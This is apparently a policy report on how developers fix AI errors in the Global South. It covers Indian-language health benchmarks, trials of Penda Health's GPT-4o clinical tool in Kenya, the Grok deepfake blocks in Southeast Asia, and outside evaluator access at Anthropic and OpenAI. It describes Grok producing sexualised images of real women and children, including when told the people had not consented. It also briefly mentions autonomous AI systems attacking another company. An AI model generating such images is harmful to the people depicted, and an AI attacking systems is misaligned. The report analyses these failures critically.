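They also cite a Microsoft Research survey of existing multilingual tests, which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one. Each test has its own gaps, so a developer with a single Kannada test can't tell whether a good score reflects the model's ability or a gap in the test.

Translating the same questions into every language lets a developer compare the scores and see whether its model does worse in Telugu than in French. The Samiksha questions differ between languages, so a lower score in Malayalam might only mean that the Malayalam questions were harder. A developer could use translated questions to find the languages where its model is weak, then local questions to find out what is wrong in each.

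Bhatia and colleagues also say that companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, even from internal tests, and to tell the communities that helped what is being improved and by how much. A test set makes this reporting easy. A developer could send the health worker in Karnataka the model's scores on her questions before and after the latest training. Neither New Delhi pledge commits a company to report back like this.

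### When the score improves and the answers don't

A model can improve on a test without becoming more useful to patients. Published questions may end up in the text that developers train on, or a developer may train narrowly on whatever the test covers. If an AI judge supplies the reward, training will favour whatever the judge scores highly. A developer using a judge whose scores barely track those of Kannada speakers could spend a lot of money on answers that GPT-4o rates highly but that do little for patients.

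Researchers who run such tests know about the problem and respond mainly by asking new questions. *PARIKSHA*, Microsoft Research's earlier test of Indian-language models, collected 90,000 human judgements on 29 models in ten languages, with repeat rounds planned at regular intervals so that developers could learn from each one. Samiksha's procedure was meant to work in other places and subjects, and Karya says the project has since collected more than 20,000 real-world queries. Open-ended questions with no reference answer are also harder for models to memorise than multiple-choice ones.

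New questions can be used to measure how much of a model's improvement comes from learning the published test. Suppose its score rises from 60% to 85% on the published questions, but only from 60% to 64% on new questions of similar difficulty written by the same people. Then 21 of the 25 points came from learning the test. The other four points are a gain only in answering questions, so the developer would still need native speakers to check a sample of real conversations to know whether patients got better advice.

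A test's owner could instead keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train on them. But then a small charity couldn't run the test before enabling a language, and outsiders couldn't check whether the questions are fair. *PARIKSHA* promised to release all its materials. An owner could also publish half the questions and keep the rest secret, but would have to replace the published half as models learned it.

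Replacing questions takes time, and the people with the most relevant knowledge have little to spare. The five health organisations in the Samiksha pilot worked unpaid. They had time for a few hour-long sessions over the project, but not for the heavier work of writing questions and answers or grading models with a detailed rubric.

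## Penda Health and OpenAI in Kenya

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Unlike most deployers, it has a working relationship with OpenAI, the company that trains its model. OpenAI paid for a study of Penda's AI tool, helped write up the results, and gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Penda should therefore be as well placed as any deployer in the Global South to get a model's errors fixed by its developer.

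### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Each time the officer finishes a key field in the patient's electronic record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model summarise Kenyan guidelines, describe how its clinics work and give examples of mistakes of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

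Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety problem and produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their decision. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The officer had missed the anaemia but added it to the diagnosis after an alert.

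An earlier version, launched in February 2024, ran only when an officer pressed a button, and many didn't press it. The automatic version replaced it in January 2025.

### The joint study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The paper's two groups add up to only 39,579, probably because two digits are swapped in the size of the group with the tool. The paper gives 20,589, and OpenAI's web page gives 20,859.) Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

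In relative terms, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The raters saw only the notes, which makes the result harder to interpret. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. An officer who examined a patient properly but didn't write it down could look worse than one whom the software had reminded to, so some of the improvement may be in the record-keeping. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a second clinician see the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics.

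Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients responded.

The tool had less effect until Penda persuaded its officers to use it. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. For officers without the tool, the software recorded the alerts but hid them. After Penda coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, the share of such visits fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

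### The randomised trial

A second group of researchers, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult helped patients and published the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

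Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

The paper does not explain the reversal. It probably arose because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13% respectively. An example with invented numbers shows how such a difference could reverse the result.

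| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

In each clinic, patients do better with the tool. But most of the patients treated with the tool attend Clinic A, where treatment fails more often, so the tool looks worse overall. The trial's adjustment largely removes this effect by comparing officers who work in the same clinic.

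Neither figure shows a benefit. The raw difference is eight patients, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, a range that includes zero effect. That means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But their reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records of officers with the tool, which supports the joint study's main finding.

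### Harmful advice and who noticed it

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs linked to red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or fully unsafe or inappropriate. Officers can reject bad advice, but they also ignored a lot of good advice. In 716 cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

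This review covers only cases where the model raised an alarm. A green tick can also be wrong, and then no pop-up appears. In the joint study, raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) examined the older, button-operated version across 1,469 visits between July and September 2024. Physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those, the advice appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. Follow-up checks found no patient harmed as a result. The 7.8% isn't comparable with the trial's 4.2%, because the reviewers looked at different versions of the tool and different kinds of output.

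Some of the mistakes came from the model's unfamiliarity with Kenyan clinics. It read "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), staff said the tool sometimes recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya and could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

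Officers could report a bad answer by clicking a thumbs-down button, but they rarely did. Between February and September 2024, 99.5% of their ratings were positive, yet physicians who sampled visits from part of that period found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of them. Penda's own audit of 100 cases, soon after the launch, had found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some, so the auditors were probably more lenient than the physicians. The physicians may have been too strict in places, since one reviewer made 10 of the 37 most serious judgements. Still, a developer that relied on in-product ratings would have learned very little about these errors.

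### What Penda fixed

Penda changed AI Consult many times before and during the joint study. These are the main fixes that Korom and colleagues and OpenAI describe.

| Problem | What Penda did |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging one red alert triggered another check on unfinished notes | Changed the rules for when the tool runs |
| Red alerts demanded more detailed histories than officers normally record | Set a more lenient threshold in the model's instructions |
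| The tool asked for tests the clinics lacked, or for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take | Adjusted the instructions and thresholds |
| General medical advice did not always fit Kenyan practice | Added local guidelines, disease patterns and Penda's own procedures |
| Responses were slow when many officers used the tool at once | Rewrote the code, which cut the average wait to under three seconds |
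| Officers ignored red alerts | Trained and coached them, and gave them individual scores |

All of these changes are in the layers around the model, which a deployer controls. Penda made them with the company that supplies its medical records software. OpenAI "consulted on further development of the copilot", so its advice may have contributed to some of them. The fixes were incomplete, since officers surveyed at the end of the study still wanted the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely on conditions such as meningitis and heart attacks.

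Changing the model would not have prevented some failures. During the first month of the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the infant's breathing, but the pop-ups did not appear reliably then, and Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them.

Other failures did involve the model, which did not suggest a safer alternative in three incidents. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the officer missed, and a child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper that describes these incidents, so the company knew about them.

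Neither the main text of that paper nor OpenAI's account reports any change to GPT-4o as a result. AI Consult used the general model without extra training, and Penda could replace that model with another. The joint study used a version from August 2024. The trial paper names a May 2025 release, although the trial began in April. Neither paper links any new version to Penda's errors.

OpenAI may have used what it learned without announcing it. At least four of the joint paper's authors also worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Such tests can influence training, but there is no public evidence that Penda's cases went into HealthBench. OpenAI also had good reason to be careful with the records, because patients had agreed to the use of their data for research, which may not cover training a commercial model.

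Fixing an error only at Penda leaves other clinics exposed to it. Adding one line to the instructions to define "FGC" would solve the problem at Penda's 16 clinics, but another Kenyan clinic using the same model would still have to discover the mistake for itself.

### Funding, publicity and independence

OpenAI funded the joint study and helped analyse the data and write the paper. Of the 18 authors, 7 worked for OpenAI and 10 for Penda, and both organisations stood to gain from a good result. The paper still reports the disappointing patient outcomes and the weak agreement between raters. The sponsors' interests probably influenced what the study measured more than what it reported, since the main outcome was errors in written notes, which the tool checks.

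OpenAI also concluded, conveniently for itself, that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". Some evidence supports this, since Penda got much better results from the same model after coaching its officers. But if the model is good enough, the remaining errors are mostly the deployer's problem, and a report like the one about the unsafe drug in pregnancy gives OpenAI little reason to change anything.

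The Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial, and the health non-profit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. The trial was not completely independent, because two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had also given Penda credits and guidance for AI Consult, though Agweyu and colleagues state that Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support. The Gates Foundation became OpenAI's partner in a separate clinic programme in January 2026, after data collection had ended but before the results were published. According to the paper, the foundation had no say in the analysis or the decision to publish.

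Even so, the trial changed what the public knows about AI Consult. Without it, the best-known result would be the 16% fall in diagnostic errors, which the Kenyan press had already reported. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) credited the joint study to Nature Medicine, though the study was a preprint. The trial team chose an outcome that mattered to patients, specified it in advance and published the result even though it showed no clear benefit.

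The trialists' institutions still had a reason to emphasise the positive results. The University of Birmingham, which employs several of the trialists, titled its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which leaves out the main outcome.

The trial team also plans to publish the notes, the model's responses and the physicians' scores for 2,000 visits, without patients' names, within a year of the paper. Any developer could turn these into a test for new models, and other clinics could use them to compare suppliers. This may be a better way for evidence from Penda's clinics to influence frontier models than the partnership itself.

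### A deployer without a partner

Most of the fixes at Penda did not require a special relationship with OpenAI. Any customer can buy access to OpenAI's models, and in the trial the model cost about four cents per patient. The trial team has published AI Consult's full instructions. Penda and its software supplier also offer a test version of the whole system for $700 plus up to $500 a month. A clinic could copy Penda's method of first running the tool with its alerts hidden and comparing them with clinicians' decisions.

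Penda's staff and systems are harder to copy. It has had electronic records since 2017 and has its own technology and clinical quality teams. Its managers could look through more than 8,000 model responses a day. A small charity might instead ask a clinician to read 100 randomly chosen responses each month. If 5% of responses were harmful, a sample of that size would include at least one harmful response more than 99% of the time. Ideally the clinician would have no stake in the tool, given how little Penda's own audit found.

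Penda also avoided the hardest problem, a model that is weak in the language clinicians use, because its officers write their notes in English. A deployer can tell a model which tests a clinic lacks, but it can't easily teach the model medical Tigrinya through a page of instructions. The deployer would have to find another model or persuade the developer to train this one better. Penda's experience gives little indication of how OpenAI would respond to such a request.

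### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in sub-Saharan Africa by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda, and the two organisations committed a total of $50 million in funding, technology and technical support (Fortune, 2026). The headline terms don't include a procedure for reporting a model's errors to OpenAI or require the company to reply. The technical support might cover error reports in practice, or the partners may have unannounced arrangements for them.

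A programme of this size could produce far more evidence than Penda. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week joint study, with the tool running in 15 clinics. At the same rate, 1,000 clinics would file about 4,000 a year. Most might have nothing to do with AI, and clinics without Penda's quality team would probably report less. But even a few hundred reports about AI could show that the same drug name causes model errors in several districts, provided somebody collects them in one place. Otherwise each clinic may fix the problem in its own instructions, as Penda did, and OpenAI may never see the pattern.

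The Gates Foundation could insist on a better reporting system by making its money conditional on a named contact at the developer, a shared report form and a deadline for replies. It has committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). But the foundation's reputation is also tied to the programme. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) already lists it among the foundation's major projects in the country. Someone outside the partnership would therefore need access to the reports, and Rwanda's health ministry could ask for that before it allows the tools into public clinics.

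## The blocking of Grok in Southeast Asia

A health ministry can set conditions before it lets an AI tool into public clinics, and a government can also block a tool that people already use. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Grok is built into the social network X, and Elon Musk controls both xAI and X.

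### From the first images to the blocks

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of other people. Grok typically refused to produce nudes but would show the person in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Many of the results appeared publicly on X. The New York Times reported that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The North Carolina Department of Justice later cited these figures in its complaint to xAI. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

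The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) wrote to X and xAI on 3 January to demand effective safeguards. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

India's IT ministry also sent X a notice. On 7 January, an official said X had replied that it was "in compliance" with Indian law (LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026), a reprint from The Hindu). The ministry found the reply inadequate and asked what X had done about the images and how it would prevent more. By 11 January, government sources were saying X had accepted its mistake, promised to obey Indian law and blocked about 3,500 pieces of content (LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026)).

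X answered Malaysia's first notice on 7 January, received a second the next day and answered it on 9 January. That day it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, whose card details would in theory make abusers easier to identify. But Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. Alexander Sabar, a senior official, said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards to stop users from making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026), an Associated Press report. The ministry also asked X to explain the harm Grok was causing. Malaysia followed on 11 January, when MCMC told internet providers to restrict Grok on websites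 and phones. The Philippines announced its block on 15 January and imposed it the next day.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | A written commitment from X with specific steps to prevent misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | A meeting, and X's confirmation that it had put the required measures in place |
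| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A pledge from xAI to remove image-manipulation features |

All three governments said they would keep watching. Sabar called the letter from X "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Indonesia had earlier warned that it might make the ban permanent.

### Why user reports were not enough

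MCMC rejected the two replies because they "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms" and did not address the risks from the tool's design and operation, according to its statement in TechNode Global (2026). X was in effect offering to remove bad images when people complained, while MCMC wanted Grok to stop making them.

An image can be removed only after the victim, or someone who knows her, finds and reports it. By then other people may have saved it, and anyone can ask Grok for another in a few seconds. If Grok refuses the original request, there is no image to find or report.

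The volume also made it impractical to review images one at a time. The New York Times figures imply at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Even if victims had found and reported every one, X would have needed more than 400 reviewers for these images alone, each working eight hours a day and spending one minute per image.

Unlike the posts that Meta's Trusted Partners report, these images came from the company's own model. When MCMC announced legal action on 13 January, it said that X and xAI could be liable even though users had written the requests, because the companies controlled Grok's design, deployment and moderation (Bernama's *MCMC To Take Legal Action Against X* (2026)).

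Malaysia had recorded only 17 complaints about Grok, including police reports and social media tags, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). MCMC's case rested on what the tool would do for anyone who asked, so it didn't need a large number of complaints.

MCMC has since had trouble getting a platform to act on its own reports. Between January and October 2026 it sent YouTube 74,703 reports of harmful content, nearly all about online gambling. YouTube responded or removed the content within a day in about 44% of the gambling cases, and 4,950 reports got no response, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026). In November MCMC sued Google, YouTube's owner, for 600 million ringgit (about $145 million), partly to recover the cost of its staff's time. The figures come from MCMC,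 which has a stake in the case. But if a national regulator can't get answers to thousands of reports, a woman who sends in a screenshot on her own has little chance of getting one.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, make a similar criticism of European rules, arguing that they act only after the harm and leave victims to find the images. They found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in, or had links to, sexual deepfakes online. They want regulators to measure success by prevention rather than removals. Reports are still needed for images that get past the safeguards, and MCMC itself urged the public to keep reporting them.

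### What X and xAI changed

The companies made two rounds of changes on X and then gave further promises to the countries that had blocked Grok.

| Date | Change or promise | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can make or edit images through Grok on X | Worldwide |
| 14 January | The Grok account on X stops editing photos of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers | Worldwide |
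| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes | Only where such images are illegal |
| 21 January | xAI promises a version without the features that allowed deepfakes | The Philippines |
| By 23 January | X confirms additional safety measures | Agreed with Malaysia |
| By 1 February | X describes several layers of protection in a letter | Agreed with Indonesia |

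The 14 January announcement, which DW quotes, covers "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" but does not mention the separate Grok app and website.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new limits, and the agency published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The reporters asked it to alter photographs and often told it that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Malwarebytes. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

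However, *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, a Reuters story reprinted by LexisNexis, notes that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing nearly as many of these images. American attorneys general also thought the measures had reduced the volume. The changes had therefore worked best in public, while users could still make such images in private.

Two other findings are harder to interpret. Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that a think tank analysed user-generated Grok content in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Such content can include invented people, so the proportion does not show how often Grok undressed real people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported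 on an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on Grok's platform. Although the difference may not matter to the victim, hosting an old image is a different failure from making a new one.

The refusals by rival systems suggest that xAI could have prevented most of this from the start. It did not lack information, since it had heard from several regulators and the world's press by early January. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law assessed Grok. The company had apparently made little effort to look for such problems, and it changed the product only when ignoring them began to hurt the company.

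### How much the blocks achieved

The 9 January limit came before any of the blocks, so they cannot have caused it. The limit fell on Ofcom's deadline and on the day of X's second reply to Malaysia, so the regulators' notices may have contributed to it.

The worldwide change of 14 January is the most important and the hardest to attribute. It came four days after Indonesia's block and three days after Malaysia's, but also two days after Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general had also just launched an investigation, according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The European Commission was also watching, though it did not announce a formal inquiry until late January. Social Media Today, a trade publication, thinks X backed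 down because it feared further bans, but offers no evidence from inside the company.

X probably had more money at stake in the United States and Europe than in Southeast Asia, but the two blocks may have mattered beyond their own markets because they showed that governments would cut Grok off. The Philippines cited them when it explained its own decision, so they made that decision easier to justify.

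The Philippine block most clearly shows what a block can achieve on its own, because it began after X had announced the worldwide change and so can't have caused it. NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that within five days xAI had contacted the government and promised to adapt Grok "specifically for the Philippines". That was a faster response than most Trusted Partners in the Internews review could expect, but the promise protected only Filipinos and would not have helped a woman in Cambodia whose photograph someone had altered.

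India also won concessions without blocking Grok, although X reportedly gave way only after Indonesia had blocked it. The known concessions to India were mainly removals and a general assurance, rather than a specific change to Grok. The blocks were therefore the main reason for the local commitments and perhaps part of the reason for the change of 14 January.

### The rest of 2026

Malaysia then tightened its rules for online platforms more generally. Two codes under its new Online Safety Act took effect on 1 June, and a month later the communications ministry was still assessing whether platforms complied (Astro Awani's *Kementerian Komunikasi nilai tahap pematuhan platform media sosial terhadap ONSA* (2026)). After the Grok block, the government had also begun reviewing its licensing rules and user thresholds so that small platforms would have to meet safety rules too.

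The larger regulators took much longer. By 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had made no findings against X. It had narrowed the inquiry to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The EU's inquiry was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle says European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce their law less strictly.

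A slow investigation can reveal faults that a ministry might never learn about if it only blocks a service. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information and discovered that, under specific conditions, some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. The fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

In the United States, a law that became enforceable in May requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, so it still depends on someone reporting them. The EU instead banned AI tools that undress people in images, and the ban took effect in early December. Two US state attorneys general also made Malaysia's argument about design when they sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (The Star's *US states sue Musk companies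 over flood of sexualised images* (2026)).

### State power as a channel

A government, unlike a charity or a trusted flagger, can act without the developer's permission. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. The Philippine telecommunications regulator blocked it within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). A blocking order can also cover services that other laws miss. Ofcom has warned that British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*), whereas Malaysia's order covered Grok's websites and apps.

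A government can also get senior people at a company to respond. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked xAI about the first two blocks, it received an email that said only "Legacy Media Lies". Nine days later, representatives of X met Malaysian officials, and the company wrote to Indonesia's minister to explain its safeguards.

This leverage depends on the size of the market. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have more than 400 million people, and they acted within a week of each other. If Laos or Eritrea imposed the same block, xAI would lose little. Small countries might do better by acting together or by making a demand that a developer has already met for a larger country.

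Blocks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. For up to three weeks, Indonesians could not use Grok even for translation or homework. Most could switch to another chatbot, which made the block less disruptive. But if a clinic depended on a blocked model, its patients could lose a service because other people had misused the model.

Governments can use the same powers for censorship. MCMC's order cited "indecent" and "grossly offensive" images alongside non-consensual ones, and officials could apply such broad terms to satire or to material about gay people. Indonesia blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation on private electronic systems, which is not specific to AI (VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*). It has also used its Pornography Act to prosecute people who make content for OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. When the British government considered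 similar action against Grok, Musk accused it of wanting to suppress free speech.

The censorship objection is fairly weak in this case, because the images harmed identifiable people who had not agreed to them. Malaysiakini's *Action against Grok* reports that Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism, which campaigns for media freedom, called the block "timely" and wanted the government to do more. But it is hard for developers to comply only with orders that have a good reason, because a company that builds a way to block bikini images in one country can also use it to block criticism of that country's leaders.

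The governments also found it hard to tell whether the companies had kept their promises. Malaysia had said it would restore access only when "effective safeguards" were in place, but it announced the restoration based on X's own confirmation (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). A Philippine official, Renato Paraiso, said of xAI's safeguards, "We checked" and "we are satisfied", without describing the checks (ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026)). Less than two weeks later, Reuters published its finding that Grok still often produced sexualised images. Its reporters may have used a version without the local restrictions, so their results don't prove that X broke its promises to any of the three governments.

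Reuters needed only nine people and 98 prompts to test Grok, so a ministry could run a similar test from a local connection, in its country's own languages, before restoring access and every month afterwards. It would need to test the app and website as well as the account on X, and to publish the results so that women who had complained could see whether anything had changed.

### Harms that bring a ban

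The Grok images were unusually likely to provoke a government. They appeared in public, and officials needed no particular language or medical training to understand them. Many were already illegal, and some of the victims were children. The company whose model made them was publicly known and could stop most of them by making the model refuse. Scams and online gambling attract official attention for some of the same reasons.

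Few of these conditions hold for the insecticide error in Tigrinya. The error reaches one patient on a private phone and may not break any law, and the service may not disclose whose model it uses. A ban would also take the service away from the patients it was meant to protect, so the developer would have little reason to believe a threat to impose one.

Governments are also unlikely to act against harms that they cause or benefit from. A ministry that uses a chatbot to turn down welfare claims has no reason to block the chatbot when it wrongly rejects people. Those people would need a court, a journalist or an independent group to take up their case.

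## Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Reuters reporters who tested Grok had the same access as any other user. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations examine unreleased models and internal records, in some cases from the companies' offices. These evaluators look for dangers such as deception rather than bad advice in clinics, but a regional group might ask for similar terms, since both developers have already granted them to outsiders.

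### What the two companies agreed to

Both companies promised closer outside scrutiny in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

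Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes the company's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

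| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records |
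| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free computing credits | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI reads the report first and can request the removal of non-public information |

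Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September it had said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A regional group that tests medical advice should accept only a very short delay.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and it obtained a clause that a regional group would want. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain the limits of its work "an essential part" of the pilot.

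Developers can still redact much of an outside evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). An East African health ministry would be unlikely to get more than the committee did. However, the evidence in a report on translation errors would be sentences and answers, which reveal much less about how a company trains its models.

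The terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI still reviewed and approved everything its outside testers published, and a sample contract in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) made even its own terms confidential. A year later, Transluce could publish a list of its conditions and promise to report which requests for access OpenAI had turned down. Three things had happened in the meantime: the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's pledge and a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Pressure therefore probably had a lot to do with OpenAI's change, and a regional group could apply less of it.

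Critics still think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

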